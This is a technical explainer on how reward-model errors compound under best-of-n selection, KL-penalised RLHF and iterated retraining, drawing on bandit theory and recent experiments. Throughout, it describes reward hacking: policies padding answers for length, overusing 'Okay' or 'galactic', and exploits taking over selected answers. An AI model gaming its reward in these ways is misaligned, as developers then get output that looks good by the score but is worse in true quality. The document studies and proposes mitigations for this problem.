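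Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that such a penalty is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model handles well, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model at the best n and at n = 512.

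| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This supports using the penalty to detect unreliable scores, but it also suggests that the reward model was close to useless for choosing answers on those benchmarks.

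### No single softness for robot policies

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. A second simulation scored up to 75 candidate movements at a time, and the researchers introduced three kinds of error into it: random noise in object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands and an arm that responded too strongly.

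Across all 60 tasks and all three errors, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect scorer. But in some groups of tasks, safe completion fell at larger n. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the scoring simulation, it fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The researchers selected these cases because they showed the effect clearly.

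Gaussian position noise also caused reversals. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from five episodes in ten at n = 5 to one in ten at n = 75. The earlier calculation doesn't apply here because it requires Gaussian error in the score. In this task, the noise passes through a scoring rule with thresholds and bonuses, so a small position error can turn a failure into a predicted success.

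The researchers then kept n at 75 and varied b, measured relative to the usual spread of the scores:

| Error in the scoring simulation | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |

No single b was best for both safety violations and safe completion under every type of error. The improvements are also modest. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so the larger differences are only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent.

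Rejecting every movement predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem either, because changing how the scores are used can't correct a violation that the scorer fails to detect. With position noise, the number of unsafe movements that the scorer passed as safe and the rule then selected rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75.

### One round leaves the model unchanged

In a bandit, an unlucky early reward does lasting damage because it reduces the chance of further pulls of that arm. Best-of-n has no such feedback, because the model draws all n answers before selection, and the selection doesn't affect what it draws for the next prompt. An overrated answer can win every time it appears without becoming more likely to appear. Best-of-n can therefore make errors worse, but it can't lock them in over time. If n = 1,000 turns out to be too high, the developer can return to n = 70 and lose nothing.

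The bandit remedies don't work here either. They rely on retrying an option to get a new reading of its value, but a reward model's error on a given answer is fixed, so repeated readings add no information. If the error in the Gaussian example were redrawn with each reading, averaging four readings of each of the 16 answers would raise the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.58. With a fixed error, new information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person or a reward model with different errors.

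### Training on the winners

The feedback returns if developers train the model on the answers that best-of-n selects, a method known as expert iteration. Suppose that training works perfectly, so that after one round the model produces answers with exactly the distribution of the winners. The probability of an answer below percentile u, measured on the original model's scale, is then u^n. In the next round, all n draws fall below u with probability (u^n)^n = u^(n²). After k rounds the probability is

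u^(n^k),

which is the distribution for best-of-n^k from the original model. The inverse temperature is n^k − 1, so it grows exponentially with the number of rounds even though n never changes. Four rounds with n = 10 are equivalent to best-of-10,000, but need only 40 draws per prompt.

All of these rounds use the same reward model with the same fixed errors. In the example with exploits, four rounds with n = 10 increase the exploits' share of the answers from 0.1% to 1%, 9.5%, 63% and finally 99.995%. True quality rises for two rounds and then collapses. After the fourth round, only one answer in 22,000 is still ordinary, so going back to a smaller n doesn't help. Even with a corrected reward model, the next pool of ten would almost certainly contain only exploits. This error lock-in doesn't require any bad luck in sampling.

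Repeated rounds can also produce preference lock-in. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers half the time each, and the reward model scores one higher by a tiny amount. Best-of-4 returns the lower-scoring answer only when all four draws produce it, which happens 6% of the time. If the model trains on the winners, the next round reduces this to 0.0015%. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Soft best-of-n would have kept the two answers almost equally common at first, since a tiny difference in scores barely affects its choice.

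In practice, training a model on best-of-n winners does not fully reproduce best-of-n sampling. Dubois and colleagues trained a model on the winners for one set of instructions and tested it on others. In simulated comparisons, it had a win rate of 41.9%, compared with 45.0% for best-of-n sampling. With human feedback and human judges, the rates were 45.7% and 50.7%. Repeating this training for k rounds therefore probably sharpens selection less than n^k suggests, but it would still compound the reward model's errors unless developers retrained the reward model between rounds.

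## RLHF against a fixed reward model with a KL penalty

Repeated training on best-of-n winners compounds a reward model's errors because each round starts from the previous round's model. RLHF with a KL penalty also trains a policy on its own scored answers, but the penalty always measures divergence from the same reference model. The optimal policy therefore depends on the reference model, the scores and β, but not on which answers the policy sampled early in the run. Unlucky early samples can affect the final policy only if training fails to reach this optimum. The reward model's fixed errors still affect the optimum because they are part of the scores that determine it.

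### How β turns score differences into odds

For two answers to the same prompt, the optimum satisfies

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If two answers have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value for every β. But a trained reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, and an error in one answer's score multiplies its odds against the other by exp(error/β).

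| β | Effect of an error of 0.1 on the odds | Share of the overrated answer, if two equally good answers start at 50:50 | Extra score an answer needs to catch up with one that started 1,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 73% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | × 7.4 | 88% | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | × 148 | 99.3% | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | × 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.07 |

If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the usual preference formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the policy would favour that answer to the same slight extent, but at β = 0.01 it would almost never give the other one. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons of the same pair, so few preference datasets could rule out an error this small.

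The last column shows the opposite problem. A large β protects against errors, but it also keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, so a good answer that starts out rare stays rare unless its score is much higher than the scores of other answers.

Lowering β often gains little reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact relationship when every answer scores 1 or 0. If the reference model is correct with probability A, the optimum is correct with probability

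A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β)).

With A = 10%, β = 0.23 is enough for 90% correct answers, and β = 0.1 gives 99.96%. Lowering β further to 0.01 can add at most 0.04 percentage points, but it increases the effect of a score error of 0.1 from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 22,000.

A β of 0.01 makes more sense if the differences that matter are around 0.1 or smaller. But the formula treats a true difference of 0.1 and an error of 0.1 the same. The two-armed bandit had the same conflict, but here more samples can't resolve it because the error is fixed. Sometimes no β works well, as in the earlier example with rare exploits, where true quality stays at or below 0.3 whatever β is.

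### Why a finite β reduces the need for exploration

With fresh noise, the penalty has a clear benefit. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies a bandit in which the learner tries to match a target distribution instead of finding the best arm. The target gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(b × mean reward), which is the KL-penalised optimum when β = 1/b and the reference model gives all arms equal probability. Regret is the distance between the learner's choice probabilities and the target. The paper uses several distance measures, including the KL distance, which is equivalent to the loss in the penalised objective.

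Their greedy algorithm pulls each arm once and then uses ordinary Boltzmann selection with a constant b, picking arms with probability proportional to exp(b × average reward). In a standard bandit, this has linear regret because it never stops pulling worse arms. Here, the goal includes pulling worse arms at a certain rate, so doing so is no longer a loss.

The paper proves that total KL regret grows only like a power of log T if the learner first pulls each arm a number of times proportional to log T. Without this warm-up, the bound grows somewhat faster, but still more slowly than any power of T. A lower bound shows that the distance in round T cannot generally shrink faster than 1/T, so the algorithm is close to optimal. Adding either a penalty or a UCB-style bonus for uncertain arms gives similar bounds.

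There are two reasons for this. The first is that at a finite b, every arm keeps a positive share of the pulls, so its average keeps improving and the variance of its error falls like 1/t. The other is that small errors cost very little in the penalised objective. The loss from playing the wrong distribution π is exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*). If the errors in the estimated rewards have variance V under the policy and are small compared with β, this is roughly

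V / (2β).

When V is proportional to 1/t, the total loss grows like log T. In a standard bandit, by contrast, the learner loses the full gap Δ whenever an error, however small, makes it pick the wrong arm.

### How the guarantee weakens as β shrinks

The theorem holds for every finite b, but the constants get worse quickly as b grows. For example, if the arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and the better arm fails on its only warm-up pull, the learner retries it with probability 1/(1 + exp(b/2)) in each round once the other arm's average has settled near 0.5. At b = 1, that probability is 38%. At b = 10, the expected wait is about 150 rounds, which hardly matters in a long run. At b = 100, which corresponds to β = 0.01, it is about 5 × 10²¹ rounds. The learner is still certain to retry the better arm eventually, but no real run lasts that long.

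The warm-up in the theorem would prevent such a start, but its length grows like b². For a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the warm-up takes about 124 pulls of each arm at b = 1, about 12,400 at b = 10, and 1.2 million at b = 100, which is longer than the whole run.

The regret bound worsens even faster as b rises because it also depends on the smallest probability in the target, which falls exponentially with b. With these two arms and a million rounds, the bound at b = 1 is about 42,000, compared with a largest possible loss of 744,000. At b = 10, the bound is over 800,000, but the largest possible loss is only about 131,000. The algorithm probably does far better than the bound. Once the averages have settled, the approximation above gives a total loss of roughly 17 points at b = 10.

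Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use this deterioration to explain why their result doesn't contradict the need for exploration in ordinary bandits. As b goes to infinity, the target becomes the best arm and the bound becomes vacuous. Their simulations used b = 1 and ten arms with mean rewards between 0 and 1, so the most likely arm in the target was at most about 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one. The simulations therefore don't show at what value of b the deterioration starts.

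### Fresh labels and a frozen reward model

This argument applies to RLHF only if the learner keeps collecting preference labels. After each batch, a greedy learner refits the reward model, moves the policy to the KL-penalised optimum for the new scores, and collects labels on answers from that policy. It never samples an answer just because the answer's score is uncertain.

A language model can't try every answer even once, so a theorem about a finite set of arms doesn't cover it. In their comparison of methods, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh credit Zhao and colleagues (2025) with a logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularised learning when the context is a prompt and there are infinitely many possible answers. That algorithm uses a UCB-style bonus. According to the comparison, another method by Zhao and colleagues avoids exploration bonuses, but its analysis covers only the quality of the final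 policy. The method in the comparison closest to RLHF, by Xiong and colleagues (2024), learns from preferences, but its bound is weaker, shrinking like 1/√T.

The penalty still helps when there are too many answers to try, because it limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward model gives each answer between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. These policies therefore overlap, so data from one is informative about all the others. At β = 1, a probability can change by a factor of at most 2.7 in either direction. At β = 0.1, the limit is 22,000, and at β = 0.01 it is about 3 × 10⁴³, so the guarantee of overlap has no practical value.

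In the most common form of RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. Training continues to produce new answers but no new labels. The variance V of the reward error under the policy therefore no longer falls as training continues, and the loss in the true objective accumulates at a roughly constant rate. With errors of standard deviation 0.1 and β = 0.1, this loss is about 0.05 per answer under the approximation. The learner's regret would still look excellent if measured with the reward model's own scores.

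The penalty does make such a mistake easier to undo. At β = 0.1, an underrated answer keeps at least 1/22,000 of its reference probability, so a policy that produces many answers may still give it occasionally, and people could then correct its score. More importantly, the optimum for a corrected reward model doesn't depend on the old one, so the developer can restart from the reference model and lose only the compute used for the first run.

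### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The optimal policy preserves the probability ratio between equally scored answers, but a neural network may be unable to represent that policy. Dymetman argues that a small β then favours narrow policies. His analysis uses the same penalised objective with scores of 1 and 0, as in RLVR.

As β approaches zero, the penalised optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed. The filtered model keeps the reference model's ratios among correct answers, so in principle even a tiny β does not lock in preferences.

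Now suppose that the network can't represent the filtered model. Between two policies that it can represent, the objective favours the more accurate one whenever

gain in the share of correct answers > β · extra KL distance.

Suppose a broad policy is correct 90% of the time and has a KL distance of 1. A narrow policy always gives the same correct answer, to which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.1%, so its KL distance is log(1,000), or 6.9. The narrow policy is 10 percentage points more accurate, but its KL distance is 5.9 higher. It therefore scores higher on the penalized objective only if the KL coefficient β is below 0.017.

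A language model can easily memorise one answer, because it only has to make each next token very likely, but matching the filtered model can require coordinating choices across the whole answer. Dymetman describes the result as a qualitative prediction, because nobody has proved that the most accurate policies available to a real network are always narrow.

He illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it has forgotten the first token by the time it picks the last. Exact gradient ascent from the reference model gave these results:

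| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. Repeating the experiment with eight random reference models gave the same pattern.

However, the policy's limited memory explains only the narrowing from nine answers to three, and the further narrowing to one is a failure of optimisation. No policy with this memory can always be correct and cover more than three answers, but one that picks any first token and copies it twice is always correct and covers three. If the reference model gave all 27 sequences equal probability, this policy would score 1 − β·log 9, while one that always gives 000 would score 1 − β·log 27. The three-answer policy is better at every β, and the same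 holds for any reference model if the policy keeps the three answers in their reference proportions.

A further test supports this reading. Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when training started from the reference model with a small β. The gradient towards correct answers is very steep at first and drives the policy close to a single answer, where softmax gradients are tiny and the small β further weakens the pull back. Sharpening too early therefore caused preference lock-in even with exact gradients and no noise. Starting instead from a policy trained with a larger β substantially reduced the collapse, so a gradual schedule helps.

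Dymetman also considers penalising KL(filtered model ‖ policy), the divergence in the opposite direction, which encourages the policy to cover all correct answers. For the policy with limited memory, the best solution by this measure was correct only about 39% of the time, up from 35% for the reference model. It was far more diverse than the collapsed policy but lost almost all the gain in accuracy. The trade-off would be less severe for a more capable policy.

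### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Early preferences can also survive because the reward model provides little pressure to change them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, while reward variance measures how far apart it scores the answers that the current policy tends to give.

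Policy gradient training depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. Suppose two answers start at 50% each and training uses exact plain gradients without a KL penalty. If one reward model scores the better answer 0.5 higher, that answer reaches 90% at time 13, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If another scores it only 0.05 higher, this takes until time 133, although both models rank the pair correctly. With a KL penalty, the size of the difference also affects the final policy. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the better answer's odds by 148, while a difference of 0.05 multiplies them by only 1.6. Compressing all the scores by a factor of ten is equivalent to raising β tenfold and taking steps a tenth as large.

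Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum at least tenfold. The theorem covers general language models but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For policies with a separate logit for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training is fast in the second case because the reward model gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

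They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they obtained figures like these:

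| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

True reward rose much more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. But true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models, and it can decline if training continues.

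Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model that the researchers had built to produce slow learning. The exact coefficients are unreliable because there were only about half a dozen reward models.

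Larger score differences also make the policy learn a reward model's errors faster, just as a smaller β does. In a second experiment with several language models and publicly available reward models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and it did not produce a higher true reward than the others. The reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another.

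Best-of-n sampling avoids the low-variance problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close its scores are. The compressed version of ArmoRM would therefore select the same answers as the original, even though RLHF works much less well with it. Ranking accuracy is a suitable criterion for choosing a reward model for best-of-n, but an incomplete one for RLHF.

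### The penalty in the code

All these calculations assume that training applies the penalty in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether it does depends on the implementation. Developers estimate the KL distance from sampled answers, usually with log(π/π_ref) for each token. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the loss and differentiating gives a gradient that averages to zero, whatever β is, so the intended penalty adds only noise.

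GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss, (π_ref/π) − 1 − log(π_ref/π). Its gradient is also biased. If an answer consists of a single token, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped. The optimum is then

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers that start at 50:50, a score error of 0.1 at β = 0.01 now gives odds of 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are 2.4 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, so the difference matters mainly when β is small. Longer answers don't have such a simple formula, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the effective β as well. The same nominal β can therefore imply very different sensitivity to errors in two training libraries.

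Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With the log ratio in the loss, training became unstable at two of the four values of β for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. Penalties with the correct gradient gave better results on mathematics and on unrelated science questions. But an automatic checker scored the answers in these runs, so they show little about how well a penalty works when a reward model trained on preferences makes errors.

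### Changing β during preference-based training

A schedule for β could start high, while the policy is still spread out, and fall later, gradually raising the limit on how sharp selection can become. If training always reached the optimum, the schedule would make no difference, because only the final β would matter. The schedule can therefore help only if training falls short of the optimum, as it did in Dymetman's small example.

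*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the closest evidence from RLHF itself. It reports that resetting the reference model, which also makes selection sharper in stages, gave a higher true reward than the theoretically equivalent smaller β. This suggests that, with a learned reward model too, the result depends on how selection reaches its final sharpness. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a β schedule, because a reset also changes the model towards which the penalty pulls the policy.

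None of these studies directly compares a constant β with one that falls to the same value, using the same frozen reward model. Razin and colleagues varied the reward model, and Shah and colleagues varied β between runs that used a checker. A useful comparison would need several random seeds, since identical set-ups can lock in different answers. It would also need a separate measure of true quality and a count of the distinct good answers that survive. If the falling schedule preserved more good answers without improving true quality, it would have reduced preference lock-in without correcting the reward model's fixed errors.

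## RLHF with a reward model retrained between rounds

In the cases so far, each option's mean reward stays the same throughout the run, an assumption called stationarity. It holds even for a flawed reward model if the model is frozen, because its errors then stay fixed too. It fails when developers retrain the reward model between rounds. They train a policy, collect new preferences on its answers, refit the reward model and resume training against the new scores. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems trained with such a loop.

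An answer's score can then change although neither the answer nor people's opinion of it has changed. Take a reward model that has learned to favour length. The policy starts to pad its answers, people mark the padded ones down, and the next reward model gives the same long answer a lower score. A fixed reward error now lasts for a round instead of the whole run. (Rewards based on the policy's own votes, and checkers whose error rates drift, also break the assumption.)

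### Why sharp selection reacts slowly

If an answer has probability p per sample, the policy needs 1/p samples on average to produce it once. At p = 0.001 that is a thousand samples, and 37% of batches that size won't contain the answer. Until the policy produces the answer, a rise in its score has no direct effect on training, because the updates use only sampled answers.

Sharpness determines how small p becomes. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the first reward model underrates one by 0.5. After training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, developers collect 1,000 comparisons, each between two independent samples from the new policy.

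| β | Share of the underrated answer | Average samples until it appears | Comparisons between the two answers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 3 | 470 |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 13 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 150 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 0.09 |

If the mistaken scores were right, people would prefer the overrated answer 62% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split by two standard errors takes about 67 comparisons between the two answers. One round provides twice that many at β = 0.2, but collecting enough would take five rounds at β = 0.1 and more than 700 rounds at β = 0.05. Retraining can therefore correct an error before it locks in, but only while selection is fairly soft.

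Noise does not cause this delay. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, low reward variance means the learner needs fewer samples to estimate rewards, but it still has to monitor arms that may improve while it isn't pulling them.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove a tradeoff between a learner's regret when rewards are fixed and its regret when they change. If its regret over T rounds is R with fixed rewards, then its regret is at least a constant times T/R on some versions of the problem in which a neglected arm temporarily becomes the best. UCB's regret grows like log T with fixed rewards, so with changing rewards it can grow at least like T/log T, which is almost linear. No learner can keep its regret below the order of √T in both cases.

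### How bandit algorithms forget

The usual remedy is to give old rewards less weight. Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of UCB that do this. One multiplies each reward's weight by a factor slightly below 1 in every round, and the other uses only the last τ rounds. When either version stops choosing an arm, the evidence on that arm shrinks, so its uncertainty bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again.

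One simulation ran three arms for 10,000 rounds. The first arm always had a success rate of 0.5, the second stayed at 0.3, and the third had 0.4 except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it had 0.9. Ordinary UCB switched to the third arm quickly when it improved but took a very long time to leave it after round 5,000. After 2,000 pulls at a success rate of 0.9, an arm needs another 8,000 at 0.4 before its plain average falls to 0.5, though UCB's bonus for the other arms shortens the wait. The windowed version averaged rewards from only about the last 1,200 rounds, so it had dropped all the outdated rewards about 1,200 rounds after the change.

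A short window discards old rewards quickly, but the learner must keep retesting arms. For two changes in a million rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of about 5,300 rounds. Choosing the window requires knowing roughly how often rewards change. Their regret bound also treats the gaps between the arms' average rewards as fixed. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that, in the worst case over all gaps, no window gives windowed UCB the slowest possible growth in regret as the number of rounds increases, even with at most one change.

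Rewards can also drift gradually. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this with a variation budget V, which limits the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean. With K arms, the lowest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve is of order

(K·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K. If V grows in proportion to T, regret is linear whatever the learner does.

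Their algorithm, Rexp3, comes close to this limit by restarting a softmax-type method at regular intervals and discarding everything it has learned. For two arms and a million rounds, it restarts about every 11,000 rounds if V = 1 and every 2,400 if V = 10. It also keeps every arm's probability above a floor of 0.4% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, so an arm waits on average at most about 240 or 110 rounds to be tried again. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) proves that restarts, windows and discounting can each give UCB the best possible order of regret under a variation budget.

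### Old labels and old policies

All of these methods have counterparts in fine-tuning. Developers could apply a window by fitting the reward model only to the latest comparisons, or apply discounting by giving older comparisons less weight. They could restart the policy from the reference model. They could also set a floor on how often neglected answers are sampled by including some of the reference model's answers in every batch of comparisons.

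But the case for discarding old labels is weaker here than in a bandit. Old rewards mislead a bandit learner because the arm has changed, whereas a person's preference between two answers usually stays valid after the policy changes. If the second round's labels train the reward model to penalize padding, the third round's policy may stop padding. Its answers will then provide no evidence against padding, so a reward model retrained without the old labels may reward padding again.

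The policy, on the other hand, does carry outdated information. In the example with β = 0.1, the first round leaves the odds between two equally good answers at 148 to 1. Suppose the second reward model scores them equally. What happens next depends on where training starts and on the reference model for the penalty:

- If training continues from the current policy and the penalty is relative to that policy, the optimum keeps the odds at 148 to 1, because equal scores preserve the starting ratio. The corrected reward model does nothing to undo the earlier error.
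- If training continues from the current policy but the penalty is relative to the original reference model, the optimum is 1 to 1. The policy moves towards it slowly, since it produces the rarer answer only once in 150 samples.
- If training restarts from the reference model, the odds are 1 to 1 from the beginning.

Restarting the policy resets b to zero between rounds, so the bandit argument against steady schedules doesn't apply.

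### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices with small models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges and supplied the gold score. In each of the four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

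The KL coefficient was 0.0001. At the optimum for that coefficient, a score difference of 0.001 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by 22,000, so training length probably limited sharpness more than the penalty did. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL distance passed about 200.

By the fourth round, retraining had prevented this collapse in every configuration that restarted the policy from its initial version. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. Using only the latest round's comparisons or a constant-size sample from all rounds worked less well. Since the constant-size sample was only slightly better than the latest data alone, most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having up to four times as many labels.

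When the reward models were small, averaging the models from different rounds, or averaging their scores, worked less well than pooling the data. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point mattered a great deal. Wolf and colleagues compared three options:

| Start of each round | What happened |
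|---|---|
| Initial policy | Gold score improved from round to round |
| Previous round's final policy | Over-optimised again in round two; average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |
| Mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved on average, but badly over-optimised runs did not recover |

The second option fits the calculation above, because the penalty was relative to each round's starting policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's falling entropy. The data may also have contributed, since a collapsed policy produces poor comparisons for the next reward model. Giving a collapsed policy a reward model from one of the successful runs would help separate the two explanations.

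Even in the best configuration, gains shrank after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge was simulated, so it can't reveal errors it shares with the reward models. The gold score also doesn't measure how many distinct good answers remained.

### Retrained and frozen reward models compared

Later rounds in that experiment had more labels as well as newer ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at equal numbers of labels, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a much larger reward model as the simulated judge. In the frozen version, all the labels were for the initial policy's answers. Another version refitted the reward model to the pooled data after every 25,600 labels and restarted the policy each time. The last two updated both the reward model and the policy after every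 64 labels, and one of them also selected the comparisons where its reward estimates were most uncertain.

All three versions with updates did much better than the frozen one. The version that selected uncertain comparisons needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the frozen version's performance with 200,000. Retraining alone doesn't account for this tenfold gain, because the way comparisons were selected and other changes to the algorithm also contributed. The paper's figure of a thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

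Continuous updating also caused problems. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapse after a certain number of batches, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. In the bandit analysis, such a constant makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it has just sampled, so the analysis doesn't explain why the constant prevented collapse here.

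*Cooper* (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one updated alongside the policy on mathematics problems, where accuracy can be checked separately from the reward. With the frozen model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated model, accuracy ended at 58.05%. Stopping the frozen run before it collapsed would have given almost the same accuracy.

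In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen reward model's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant decline over 310 steps in the stable runs. However, every run that used the model's continuous score as the reward eventually got worse, with answers drifting in length. Some developers still use a frozen reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a released model trained against an off-the-shelf one with a length penalty, while its developers monitored a separate benchmark.

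Retraining can also fail to stop over-optimisation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for counselling and creative writing. With a frozen reward model, the score on the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". When they retrained the reward model on the flaws they had discovered, the policy still over-optimised it.

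Their own method changes the total reward during the run without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, another language model checks 32 recent answers for suspicious patterns and may add a penalty for one of them. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Use of "Okay" kept rising until a penalty explicitly covered it.

### Answers that the policy no longer gives

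New data from the current policy are much better at exposing overrated answers than underrated ones. Overrated answers become common, so people see them often and can mark them down. The next reward model gets little evidence about underrated answers, because they become rare, and it may repeat the mistake. The search for suspicious patterns is limited in the same way, since it can only find patterns that the policy still produces.

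Concentrated sampling can change scores even when the labels are perfect. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's effective score is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 95% and B to C 90%. If all three are equally common, B's score is 0.60 (counting a comparison with itself as a tie). B's score drops to 0.45 once C has disappeared and A and B are equally common, and to 0.40 if nearly every answer is A. A's lead over B grows from 0.083 to 0.10 when C disappears.

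Chen and colleagues prove that a policy can move towards a single answer when it supplies both the samples and the reference model for the next round. If preferences are cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can oscillate instead. Less aggressive updates and less reliance on the policy's own samples can guarantee stability. A reward model based on the usual preference formula can avoid the effect if people's preferences follow that formula exactly and there is enough data. With finite data, the reward model must still extrapolate to answers that the policy has stopped giving.

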